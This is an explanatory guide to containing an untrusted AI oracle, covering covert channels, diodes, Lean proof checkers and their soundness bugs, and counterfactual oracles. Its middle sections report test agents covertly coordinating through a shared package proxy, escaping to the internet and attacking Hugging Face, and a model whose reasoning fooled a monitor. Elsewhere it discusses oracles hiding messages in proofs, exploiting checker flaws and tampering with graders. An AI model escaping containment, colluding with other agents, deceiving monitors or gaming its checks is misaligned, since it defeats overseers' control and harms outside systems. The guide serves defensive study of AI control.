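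An oracle cannot be noninterfering with its reader, because its answers are supposed to affect what the reader sees. But the operator can require noninterference between queries, so that Tuesday's question produces the same answer whether or not Monday's query happened. If the computation is exactly reproducible, the operator can test this by giving Tuesday's question to a fresh copy with the same random seed. A different answer would mean that something had survived the reset between queries.

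Matching answers would not prove that the reset worked, because the oracle might not have used an available channel. Like other safety claims, the claim that no channel exists is a Π₁ statement, but it can have a finite proof. The guide describes a theorem by Goguen and Meseguer under which it is enough to show that no single input from X ever changes the system in a way that Y could detect, immediately or later. Showing this is practical for a small gate with a few variables, but much harder for a whole operating system.

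### How much leakage is acceptable

The guide also explains how to calculate the maximum rate at which a channel could carry information. Other programs running on the same computer can interrupt a covert signal and cut its rate by as much as 75%. Analysts have to ignore this reduction in their calculations, because the sender might wait until the other programs are less active.

The 1980s Defense Department standard that the guide explains classed a channel as high-bandwidth if it could carry more than 100 bits per second, roughly the speed of many computer terminals at the time. It treated channels slower than 1 bit per second as acceptable in most settings, and called for systems to be able to record the use of any channel faster than one bit every ten seconds.

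These thresholds are reasonable for protecting large files. At 1 bit per second, a one-terabyte model would take about 250,000 years to leak. But the thresholds are much too high for an oracle whose operator worries about short messages. One bit every ten seconds is 8,640 bits a day, more than the 5,044-bit limit for a thousand answers from a list of 32. An operator should therefore limit the leakage per episode and subtract from the bit budget the capacity of any channel that remains open.

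Current US government practice still includes covert channel analysis but rarely requires it. CSF Tools' *SC-31* reproduces the relevant entry from the National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue of security controls, under which an organisation identifies possible covert channels and estimates their maximum bandwidth. Cloudaware's *SC-31 Covert Channel Analysis* lists three optional additions: testing whether the channels are exploitable, capping their bandwidth, and measuring it in the system's working environment. None of the catalogue's default sets of controls includes the analysis, even for systems where a breach would do the most damage, so an oracle's operator would have to choose to add it.

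### OpenAI's package proxy

The July 2026 escape from OpenAI's test environment, described earlier, began as a covert channel. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company had given many agents a shared login for the package registry, a proxy that fetched software for them.

On May 12, an agent that needed a missing file left a note on the proxy: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and wrote their own, and the proxy became a message board. The login OpenAI had provided let them write files there, so they didn't need to exploit a security flaw. By late May, agents had also used the proxy to reach the internet, partly with information from the board.

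OpenAI's staff and monitoring systems noticed several parts of this before the attack on Hugging Face became public:

| Date in 2026 | What they noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent use the message board, and saw forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant the board was |
| June 27 | An alert led responders to an evaluation that was using the proxy as a message board | On-call staff advised that the evaluation need not stop |
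| July 5 | An outage revealed that agents had taken control of the proxy | OpenAI took it offline, fixed the known flaws and resumed evaluations on July 7 |

Rebuilding the proxy erased the board. On July 8, agents created a new one by writing messages in folder names instead of in files. They also found another way through the proxy to the internet, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. On July 20, OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the unapproved channel between July 7 and 13.

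A shared resource matrix would probably have exposed the message board before any agent used it, because its row for the proxy's files would have shown that agents could both write and read them. A thorough matrix would have listed folder names separately. The method would have been much less likely to reveal the unknown flaws that gave agents access to the internet.

A diode could have closed the exit through the proxy. OpenAI would have had to choose packages in advance and send them inward, with no path for requests to travel back. Agents would have had to manage without any package OpenAI left out. But a diode at the edge of the environment would not have affected messages between agents inside it. To stop those, each agent would have needed its own read-only copy of the packages. The diode would also have achieved little if agents could have reached another of OpenAI's networks by a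 different route.

The agents had a reason to look for a way out. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. This is another argument for letting an oracle reply "nothing found", although that helps only if its training doesn't penalize giving up.

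### Anthropic's open connection

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, and Anthropic later found a fourth. In each, the instructions said that the Claude model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open, so the model did not need to escape. The models searched for their fictional targets and broke into real systems.

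Nobody noticed at the time, although the evidence was in the transcripts. Some models wrote that the systems looked real, and one stopped its attack after concluding that its target was real. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards. It had also relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

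Reading the models' reasoning would not have been a complete safeguard either. When Anthropic tested new monitors on the old transcripts, those that reviewed the reasoning after the fact missed the most serious incident. The model had repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, and the monitors accepted its reasoning.

Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. A diode would have helped if it had replaced the open connection, because no software setting can turn it into a two-way link, but not if it had been installed beside a connection that nobody knew about. The NCSC and its partners make a similar point about factories, where a radio link forms part of the boundary even if no network diagram shows it. An oracle's operator should therefore trace every cable and remove every wireless device from the machine.

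All of these systems were agents with tools, not oracles. They could run commands and install software, and they had instructions to attack computers. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours. An oracle that answers one question without tools and then restarts has far fewer opportunities to get out, so the incidents are poor evidence of how often one would. They are more useful for showing how easily capable organisations can be wrong about which connections exist. An oracle also becomes more like an agent if the operator lets it run programs inside its box to work out an answer.

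Anthropic now asks its partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to allow only one outside connection, to the model itself. It also asks them to have the model under test try to escape and report any success, under close supervision and preferably inside a second sandbox. This test is sensible for a cooperative model, but a scheming oracle could find a way out, report that it had found none, and use it later. The operator should therefore have a different model look for escape routes.

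## Checking an answer before it is released

A one-way path can guarantee that an answer has the right form, but not that it is true. When the oracle in the earlier example named function 31 of file 212, the gate could confirm that the function exists, but not that it contains a bug. The checker, a program inside the release gate, tests the answer itself. The oracle may write anything inside its box, but the gate releases only what the checker accepts.

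A dishonest oracle can get a false answer released only through a flaw in the checker or in the specification, which states precisely what an answer must satisfy. It can still withhold an answer or choose among correct ones. Proof checkers are the most developed kind of checker.

### From a theorem to a verdict

In Lean, the language introduced earlier, a small program called the kernel decides whether a proof is valid. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in lecture notes titled *Lean*, prove that if "p and q" is true, then "q and p" is true. The proof is `And.intro h.right h.left`, where h stands for an assumed proof of "p and q". The kernel checks it in four steps:

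1. `h.right` takes the second half of h, so it is a proof of q.
2. `h.left` takes the first half, so it is a proof of p.
3. `And.intro` joins two proofs in the order given, which makes a proof of "q and p".
4. This matches the theorem, so the kernel accepts.

If the oracle had written the two halves in the opposite order, it would have proved "p and q". That doesn't match the theorem, so the kernel would reject it. A long proof may need many millions of such steps, but none requires insight. Lean's main kernel is only about 8,000 lines of code.

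Before the oracle starts work, people write a challenge file that states the theorem, with the word `sorry` in place of the proof. The oracle returns a solution file. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, a tool called comparator then checks that the theorem and every definition it uses are the same in both files, that the kernel accepts the proof, and that the proof uses only permitted axioms.

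The slides *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* include a tiny challenge in which the solver must give a number and prove that it is greater than 37. The sample solution is 38. This would be a poor challenge for an oracle, because every larger number also passes and a long enough number can encode a message. If the solver had to give the smallest whole number above 37, only 38 would pass.

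Sarma and Hay made an early case for this kind of checking in 2017, when they examined computer algebra programs, which calculate answers without proving them. Such a program may give the integral of xⁿ as xⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1), which fails at n = −1, where the correct answer is ln x. They worried that a superintelligent system could exploit errors like this.

One proposed solution is to build the algebra program inside a theorem prover that proves every simplification, but existing algebra programs took hundreds of person-years to build. An easier proposal was to flag the unproved steps and give each a rough level of confidence. That is reasonable for a program that makes occasional mistakes, but a hostile oracle could build its argument around whichever step was most likely to be wrong.

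### Certifying the Riemann proof

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, long before anyone could have read it.

A trusted formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already part of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it. The statement is that every complex number s at which the zeta function equals zero has real part 1/2, except for −2, −4, −6 and so on. It also excludes s = 1, where the zeta function has no true value but Lean assigns it one, because Lean gives every function a value everywhere.

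A volunteer file isolated this statement, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was the same. Dozens of people compiled the library and obtained identical copies of the exported proof, which several checkers then accepted. Sutherland (2026) recorded many of the results on the first day in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*:

| Checker | Result on the first day |
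|---|---|
| nanoda, written independently in Rust | Accepted in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads |
| con-leche, latest version | Accepted in just over 3 minutes on 64 threads |
| lean4lean | Accepted all 175,187 modules, five of them only after Sutherland raised a limit on computing steps |
| con-leche and con-ron, older versions | Declined, because they did not support one construction in the proof |

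An oracle's operator should decide in advance how the gate will treat timeouts, refusals and rejections. A checker that runs out of steps has neither accepted the proof nor found an error in it. The gate should treat all three outcomes like any other failure, sending the same message at the same fixed time.

Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, and Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, which uses the same family of models. This hardly matters for the Riemann hypothesis, because so many other people checked the proof. But an operator who distrusts an oracle should not use that oracle, or a closely related model, to check the oracle's answers.

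### What the verdict depends on

An "accepted" is only as reliable as the things the checker depends on.

| Component | How it can fail | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | A bug lets through an invalid step | Independent or formally verified checkers |
| Compiler | Compiled code gives a different result from its logical definition | Forbid proofs that rely on compiled calculations |
| Hardware | A fault or tampering changes the verdict | Repeat the check on separate machines |
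| Axioms | The proof assumes what it should prove, or the axioms contradict each other | Permit only a short list of standard axioms |
| Statement | The theorem does not mean what people intended | Have experts review it before the oracle sees it |

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance, that Lean's kernel wrongly accepted. De Moura (2026), Lean's creator, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel did not check certain arguments in one kind of data type, so a malformed argument could make it accept a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, including the negation of the Collatz conjecture. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving the bug report.

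The disproof had also passed a week-old version of nanoda. That version examined the place the kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug, and the disproof was built to get past both checkers. The lean4lean checker shared the kernel's bug because its developer had adapted that code from the kernel. An AI system at OpenAI later found other mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them.

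Independent checkers are valuable, but an operator should not multiply their error rates, because an oracle that knows both programs can search for a proof that exploits a bug in each. If each of two checkers wrongly accepts one flawed proof in a thousand, multiplying gives a one-in-a-million chance that both accept the same flawed proof, but this assumes that flawed proofs arise by accident.

A verified checker offers stronger protection. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how a spike in bug reports led to con-leche, a checker with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem. The proof assumes that standard set theory is consistent, and it covers the checker's code but not the computer running it, so a hardware fault could still change the verdict.

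The compiler caused a separate problem in September. Lean can run a long calculation as compiled code and accept the result as an axiom. Freer and Subramanian note that this can be 10,000 times faster than checking the calculation in the kernel. Trail of Bits (2026), a security company, found a text function whose compiled code contradicted its logical definition. Given an enormous starting position, the function should return nothing according to its definition, but the compiled code returned the whole text. The company's *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* uses this contradiction to "prove" the theorem in a few lines.

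Lean's editor showed its usual signs of success, but the list of axioms revealed the compiled calculation. Alpöge's library used Lean 4.33.1, which has this bug. Sutherland's audit found only Lean's three standard axioms, so the Riemann proof could not have relied on the bug. The error came from a fast calculation that the prover accepted without proof, a modern version of Sarma and Hay's concern.

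Checking the axioms also catches an oracle that declares the theorem itself as an axiom and then proves it in one line. Lean's logic could still be inconsistent, though the chance is small. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, cites a 1997 result that translates a close relative of this logic into set theory with additional assumptions about very large infinite sets. A contradiction in the related logic would therefore also be a contradiction in the extended set theory.

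### When the proof attacks the checker

A Lean file can contain programs that run while it compiles. When Anthropic asked the mathematician who writes the blog Xena to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he compiled it in a sandbox because AI-written code could in theory delete his files. His own machine ran out of memory, and he finished on one with 96 processor cores (Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, 2026).

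The Lean Language Reference treats unreviewed AI proofs as potentially malicious. Building one without protection could compromise the computer, and later checks on that machine could then not be trusted. Comparator, a proof-checking tool, therefore builds the proof in a sandbox, exports it as plain data and checks that data outside the sandbox. Lean's instructions for the tool assume that the proof cannot escape the sandbox and that the user has no special privileges on the machine.

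The operator can avoid building the proof on a trusted machine by having the oracle compile it inside its own box and send only the exported data across the diode. The checker then has to read hostile data but never run hostile code. The export can still be large, as with the 61.6 gigabytes for Alpöge's proof, so the gate needs a size limit and a simple, well-tested parser.

Some convenient checkers are unsuitable for this purpose. The company Axiom warns in the documentation for its *verify_proof* tool that a creative adversary could make an invalid proof look valid. After the July bug, some people suggested restricting the Lean features that had made the attack possible. De Moura rejected this because an attacker could bypass those features and write a malicious file directly, so the kernel itself has to reject bad input.

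Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, two writers bet $256 on whether an AI-written proof will ever pass comparator by exploiting a flaw. Both agree this would be a serious case of misalignment. The evidence so far suggests such attacks are rare among current agents, but we can infer little from it about a more capable oracle with a strong reason to attack.

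### Proving the wrong theorem

A kernel cannot check whether a theorem's formal statement matches what people meant. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This statement is false in Lean because the natural numbers there include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

This mistake is fairly harmless because nobody can prove the false statement, but a mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. Freer and Subramanian give an example about derivatives, which measure a curve's slope. The graph of √x becomes vertical at x = 0, so it has no derivative there, but Lean sets the derivative to 0. One of Mathlib's derivative theorems is formally true at that point only because of this convention. An engineer who took the 0 to mean that the curve is flat there would get the slope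 badly wrong.

A valid proof may also prove less than its title suggests. OpenAI's October catalogue included Lean code for 290 results, and according to Xena, about 38 of these files do not state their paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that they did. One paper's claimed result is Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary.

Some statements are too long to check by eye. A proposed formal version of the Hodge conjecture depends on more than 10,000 lines of definitions outside Mathlib. Axiom's formal classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of important definitions, which AI wrote. In November, the Xena Project knew of nobody who had carefully checked the definitions of the most unusual groups.

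Xena considers Axiom's proof of the theorem by far the best evidence that the definitions are right. The proof is good evidence against accidental errors, since a random mistake would probably make such an intricate theorem false. But it is poor evidence if an untrusted oracle wrote the definitions, because the oracle could have chosen them to make the theorem provable.

People should therefore write the specification, or at least review every definition in it, before the oracle begins. They can also test it with simple cases. For example, substituting zeros into the faulty Fermat statement exposes the error immediately. The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually good case because experts had formalised and examined the statement before anyone had a proof.

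### How much of the proof to release

Once the checker accepts a proof, the gate can release either the proof or only the verdict. The exported Riemann proof is 7.7 gigabytes compressed, or about 62 billion bits, while the verdict "accepted" carries only one bit.

One bit is enough for some purposes. Alpöge's theorem includes the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which guarantees that a fast test for prime numbers always gives the right answer. A programmer could use that test knowing only that the theorem is true. But mathematicians would not see the new ideas in the proof, and nobody outside the gate could repeat the check.

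There are several options in between:

| What the gate releases | Size, or the choice left to the oracle | What readers gain |
|---|---|---|
| Full exported proof | About 62 billion bits, compressed | They can study and recheck everything |
| A 76,000-line version | About 30 million bits, at 50 characters a line | The same, with far less to read |
| The shortest proof, or the first alphabetically if several tie | 1 bit, if the gate can confirm that it is the shortest | They can study it, though it may be hard to follow |
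| The verdict and a zero-knowledge proof made by the gate | 1 bit | Outsiders can confirm that a valid proof exists |
| The verdict alone | 1 bit | They can use the theorem if they trust the gate |

The 76,000-line version appeared on November 25, and Rubinstein (2026) reports computer checks of it in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Shortening a proof can remove places to hide a message, even when the result is not the shortest possible. Hales describes a formal proof about packing spheres in 24 dimensions that was shortened from about 500,000 lines to 200,000. Shortening helps when a trusted program removes the unused steps, but if the oracle does it, the oracle can keep a hidden message in the proof.

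*What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (Christiano, 2010) describes a way to obtain the shortest proof of a statement. A fresh copy of the AI answers each question, and a filter reports only whether that copy supplied a valid proof of the requested form. Suppose the shortest proof is 101 in binary. The operator asks for proofs of length 1, 2 and 3, and only the last request succeeds. The operator then asks for a three-digit proof starting with 0, which fails, then one starting with 10, which succeeds, and then one starting with 100, which fails. The proof must therefore be 101, and the operator has learned this without any copy choosing the answer.

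The method relies on every copy answering whenever it can. If the copies all withheld the shortest proof, the search would continue to a longer one, which might contain a message. Christiano expected the threat of punishment to prevent this, but readers objected that the copies might coordinate without communicating, by predicting one another's reasoning. Christiano later added that the scheme "doesn't work at all".

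One entrant in Armstrong's contest proposed using a proof that no shorter proof exists, which would remove the need to trust the copies. But there are about 10³⁰ possible texts shorter than 100 bits, and there may be no quick way to rule them all out. Fischer's random filter avoids this problem by accepting some risk.

Mathematicians can recover some understanding with much less information from the oracle by writing intermediate statements themselves. If they ask for a verdict on each of 40 possible steps, the oracle can send at most 40 bits, and they learn which of their ideas are worth pursuing. For the zero-knowledge option, Freer and Subramanian mention zkPi, a system that works from Lean theorems. The gate should generate the zero-knowledge proof, because an oracle could encode a message in the random choices involved.

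### Tests and proofs for software

If an answer is a program, the gate can test it on examples or require a proof that it meets a specification. A proof can cover every input, but tests work badly against deliberate sabotage because they can miss the input that triggers it. Suppose an oracle writes a program that misbehaves only when it receives one particular 64-bit number. There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ such numbers, so even at 100 million tests a night, trying them all would take about 500 million years.

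However, a proof covers only the properties that somebody wrote down. Freer and Subramanian's notes include a small program that reads a list of "allow" and "deny" decisions and should refuse access if any of them is "deny". They prove that it does so for every list. But the program also refuses access when every decision is "allow", because it skips past each "allow" and then denies access at the end of the list. The program is useless because it never grants access, even though the theorem is true.

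One test on a list containing a single "allow" would have exposed the mistake. The specification also needed to require that a non-empty list with no "deny" grants access. An operator should therefore use both proofs, to rule out rare failures, and tests, to find obvious omissions in the specification.

AWS does this with Cedar, a language for access rules. Its engineers wrote a 1,700-line model in Lean and 5,700 lines of proofs about it. The production program is 15,700 lines of Rust, and every night AWS runs 100 million tests that compare it with the model. No new version ships unless the model, proofs and tests all pass. The Lean work found four bugs that testing had missed.

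The proofs cover only the model, so the tests could still miss a hidden trigger in the Rust program. For code from an untrusted oracle, the proof should cover the program that will run. Microsoft's Aeneas project is a step toward this because it translates Rust programs into Lean. The operator still has to trust the translation and the Rust compiler.

### Answers that must follow published rules

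In *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026) extend formal checking to regulated decisions. In their method, called proof-carrying output, an AI system returns each answer with a proof that the answer complies with a published rule. A named authority writes the rule as a compliance predicate, φ. For a signed input x and an answer y, φ(x, y) equals 1 if the answer complies and 0 if it does not, and a program must always be able to determine which.

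Suppose a country taxes the first $20,000 of income at 10% and the rest at 20%. On an income of $50,000, the tax is $2,000 + $6,000 = $8,000. With x = 50,000, φ equals 1 only for y = 8,000, so the oracle cannot choose between acceptable answers. But the gate could calculate this tax itself, just as Lampson's customer could calculate the bill. An oracle is more useful when finding a good answer is harder than checking it, for example when choosing among many legal combinations of deductions.

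Before acting on an answer, the user records a cryptographic commitment to the query, rule, output, proof, checker version and time in a ledger that nobody can rewrite. The commitment keeps these details secret until an audit. The record helps establish who relied on what, but it doesn't make a bad answer any safer.

Avni and colleagues built three working examples, covering tax calculations, whether a self-driving vehicle complies with its rules, and the transparency of recommendations. The vehicle example uses a logic for signals that change over time, which can express rules like "stay at least 10 metres from the car ahead for the next 30 seconds".

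These checks do not cover ordinary prose, the authenticity of inputs or the correctness of the specification. If someone signs a false statement of income, the system can prove that the tax is correct for the stated income, even though it is not what the person owes. If the authority omits a rule about braking, a vehicle can comply with every published rule and still cause a crash. The method suits narrow decisions with reliable records and explicit rules, not most requests for advice.

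### Spot checks on human judgement

Some answers depend on many judgements that only people can make. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, an ICML paper, study how to verify such answers while asking people very few questions. An untrusted AI, the prover, exchanges messages with a much weaker verifier, which can also consult a person or a database. (The paper calls this consulted source an "oracle", a different use of the word.)

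Earlier proposals had two AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. Chen and colleagues object that debate requires the two systems to be equally capable and one of them to be truthful. Their method needs only one prover, but it can't work for every problem. Other researchers had already proved that if the result depends on every judgement, the verifier may have to check them all.

The main assumption is robustness, meaning that the result stays the same if a small fraction of the judgements change. Suppose an AI reports that most of 10,000 letters to a ministry support a new road, and that changing any 1% of its judgements about the letters would not alter the result. To make a false result look true, the AI would have to misreport more than 100 letters. If people read 500 letters chosen at random, they have at least a 99.3% chance of finding a misreported one.

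Verification is harder if the AI uses some judgements to decide what to ask next, because it could change its account of earlier answers after learning which ones the verifier will inspect. Chen and colleagues prevent this by having the AI send checksums of all the answers at the start. These are short values calculated from the answers, and later steps prove that the answers are consistent with them.

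Robustness is a demanding assumption. Chen and colleagues give a long legal contract as an example of a document that is expensive to check, but one dishonest clause can ruin a contract. If one clause in 10,000 is dishonest, a random sample of 500 will include it only 5% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest asking several people each question and taking the majority answer, which reduces human error. But with three people per clause, changing two of the 30,000 answers would still hide the bad clause.

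The other version of their method needs only one query but assumes that the consulted source behaves like a low-degree polynomial. Two different polynomials in one variable of degree 100 can agree at no more than 100 points, so if the verifier picks a point at random from a million, a false polynomial has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching the true one there.

Any database can be converted into this form, but a value at a new point may depend on every entry, so someone trustworthy has to calculate it. Human judgement has no known structure of this kind.

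Some of these protocols are secure even against a prover with unlimited computing power, while the more efficient ones assume the prover cannot break certain cryptography. An operator who fears a very capable oracle has reason to use the stronger kind despite the extra computation. The exchange can involve many rounds of messages, so it should take place between the oracle and a program in the gate. The people consulted may still have to read passages the oracle wrote, which would give it a chance to persuade them. That risk is much smaller if they judge material from elsewhere, such as the letters to the ministry.

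## Asking for predictions that do not steer the outcome

A checker can test a proof or a program as soon as it arrives, but nobody can test a forecast until the event has happened. By then, people may have read the forecast and acted on it. *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles* discusses Armstrong's example of an oracle that predicts a company's share price will fall to zero. Investors and customers lose confidence because of the forecast, and the company goes bankrupt, which makes the forecast accurate.

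No answer type prevents a prediction from steering the outcome. An oracle limited to giving a share price can still answer zero, and if the question is whether the company will survive, a one-bit answer is enough to ruin it.

Scoring the oracle for accuracy gives it a motive to steer the outcome, even if it has no grudge against the company. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, points out that the standard ways of scoring forecasts give higher expected scores when the outcome is closer to certain. A forecaster that can influence events therefore gains by making the world more predictable. Hudson's worst case is human extinction, because dead humans are much more predictable than live ones.

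*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) gives a milder example. A founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will also read the answer. If the oracle announces 10%, they lose heart and 10% becomes correct. Announcing 80% or 90% would likewise make that figure correct. Suppose the oracle's penalty is the squared difference between its forecast and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. A correct forecast of probability p then has an average penalty of p(1 − p), which is 0.16 at 80% but 0.09 at both 10% and 90%. This penalty gives the oracle a reason to avoid 80% but no reason to prefer 90% to 10%, even though the founder prefers 90%.

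### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle removes this motive by rewarding the oracle only when its answer cannot influence anyone. They call the hiding of an answer an erasure, and write E for the event that one occurs. Each question goes through five steps:

1. The operator asks for the value of F, a quantity that somebody can measure later, such as a company's profit next quarter.
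2. The oracle gives its answer, o, without knowing whether an erasure will occur.
3. A random draw decides, with perhaps a 1% chance of an erasure.
4. If there is no erasure, the oracle receives a reward of 0 and shuts down. Only then does the operator read o.
5. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads o. An automatic system stores it, waits for the true value of F from a source chosen in advance, and calculates the reward.

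The reward is R = I_E × S(F, o), where I_E is 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 otherwise, and S is a score for accuracy. To make honesty the best policy, Armstrong and O'Rourke use a proper scoring rule:

S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o)g′(o)

Here g can be any smooth function whose graph bends upward everywhere, and g′(o) is its slope at o. If the oracle's expected value for F is μ, its expected score is g(o) + (μ − o)g′(o), which is the height at μ of the tangent to the graph at o. Because the graph bends upward, it lies above each tangent except at the point where they touch. The expected score is therefore g(μ) if the oracle answers μ, and lower if it gives any other answer.

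With g(o) = o², the score becomes 2Fo − o². If F is equally likely to be 4 or 8, the oracle's expected score is 32 for answering either 4 or 8, and 36 for answering the average, 6.

The oracle is rewarded only when its answer is erased, so its expected reward is the probability of an erasure times its expected score when one occurs. That probability is the same for every answer, so it doesn't change which answer is best. When an erasure occurs, nobody reads the answer o, so F cannot depend on it. The best answer is therefore E(F | E), the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. Because the oracle gets no reward when somebody reads its answer, designing the answer to manipulate the reader usually lowers its expected reward.

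*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes the same argument with a diagram of two parallel worlds, one where people read the oracle's answer and one where they don't. The reward depends only on the world where nobody reads the answer, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the other one.

The design sets no limit on the length of an answer, and the operator can ask several questions in one episode by adding up their scores. But all the protection then comes from the oracle's incentives, so an operator who isn't sure of them should also keep the short answer type and the bit budget.

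### The 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on 26 fictional companies. If nobody reads the forecast, the first company makes a profit of 25, the second 24, and so on down to 0. If people read it, the company's profit is 0.7 times that figure plus 0.6 times the forecast. The oracle was a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. It predicted profit from a company's name and learned only from erasures.

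Its error on unread forecasts fell to zero, as the theory predicts, but its error on published forecasts did not. For a company with an unread value of 6, the trained oracle says 6, and the actual profit is 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The operator cannot fix this simply by publishing 7.8, because the profit would then rise again:

| Published forecast | Actual profit | Error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | – |
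| 6 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| 7.8 | 8.88 | 1.08 |
| 10.5 | 10.5 | 0 |

A self-confirming forecast x satisfies x = 4.2 + 0.6x, so x = 10.5. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would settle on 10.5, and its record would look perfect. With a counterfactual oracle, the outcome is always 30% higher than the published forecast, but the oracle has not chosen that outcome.

### What the design costs

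The oracle learns slowly. At a 1% erasure rate, it needs about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 lessons, and it can't learn from any of them until the outcome is known. Raising the rate to 10% cuts this to 10,000 questions, but the operator then loses one answer in ten. Some erasures also require expensive tests. Armstrong and O'Rorke note that an oracle can usefully predict whether a medical treatment will work only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure.

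Participants in *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles* also worried that the zero rewards in the other 99% of episodes could interfere with a system's learning. One suggested skipping the update in those episodes and training the oracle on older data before deploying it. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* describes the result as ordinary supervised learning in which a random draw picks the training examples after the oracle has answered. Because the oracle cannot distinguish in advance which questions will be used for training, its performance on those questions is good evidence of its performance on the rest.

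The automatic scoring must also be tamper-proof. In the discussion of that post, Alex Turner objected that a physical machine does the grading, so an oracle optimizing for a high score might try to hack it. Securing the grader would then be the same problem as building a secure box. The reply was that the grader can be extremely simple, since it only has to store a number and later measure its distance from the true value. This simplicity makes tampering much harder and is another reason to keep answers short and numerical.

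Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against putting the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first oracle may anticipate this. Its best answer then describes a world in which people have read the second oracle's forecast. In the company example, if the second oracle forecasts 6 and the operator publishes it, the profit is 7.8, so the first oracle learns to forecast 7.8. If operators replaced every erased answer by asking another oracle of the same design, the only consistent answer would be 10.5, which is the self-confirming forecast again, even though no oracle had ever been rewarded for an answer that people read.

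A reader of Armstrong's post *Oracle paper* suggested having the oracle assume that all its later answers will go unread too. Armstrong replied that this would base every answer on a very unlikely world. With a 1% erasure rate, three erasures in a row happen one time in a million, and the people in that world would probably behave strangely out of frustration. Armstrong preferred to make erasures rarer and forbid asking again.

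That rule is harder to enforce across organisations. If several investment firms run their own counterfactual oracles and each randomly decides when to hide its oracle's forecast, one firm's forecast can be hidden while its rivals' forecasts are moving the market. The oracles then learn from outcomes that other oracles' forecasts have influenced. The firms could avoid this by using a single random draw to hide all their forecasts at once, but competitors have little reason to cooperate.

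Heitzig's more basic objection is that the forecast "describes the wrong world", because it assumes nobody reads the answer and the operator has now read it. This is a serious defect if the operator wants to know next quarter's profit, but it can be an advantage in a warning. If an oracle predicts that a dam will fail unless someone is alerted, engineers who read the forecast can repair the dam and prevent the failure.

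### Questions whose answers people always read

A low-bandwidth oracle, which picks its answer from a short vetted list, has no erasures, so its operator has to choose questions carefully to keep the answers from steering the outcome. The safest questions are those whose outcome doesn't depend on the answer, such as which of 32 asteroids will pass closest to the Earth this year.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also allow questions that are top-answer-preserving. Let the list L include a blank answer, ∅, and let R(o′) be the reward that answer o′ would earn. A question is top-answer-preserving if

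argmax E(R(o′) | o = ∅) = argmax E(R(o′)),

where argmax means the answer in L with the highest expected reward. In other words, the answer that would score best if the oracle stayed silent is still the best one when it speaks. The answer may change the world, as long as it doesn't change which answer is right.

Suppose the question is which of three companies will make the largest profit, and being named raises a company's profit by 10%. If the profits would otherwise be 25, 15 and 10, the question is top-answer-preserving, because naming the second company would raise its profit only to 16.5 and the first would still make the most. If the profits would otherwise be 25, 24 and 10, naming the second company would raise its profit to 26.4 and put it first. Naming either of the first two companies would then give a correct prediction, so the oracle's choice between them would determine which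 one makes the largest profit.

The worst questions let the oracle turn an unlikely outcome into a likely one just by naming it. If the question is "Which of these 32 banks will fail next month?", naming a healthy bank could start a run on it. Vetting the list of possible answers doesn't help, since each answer is only the name of a bank.

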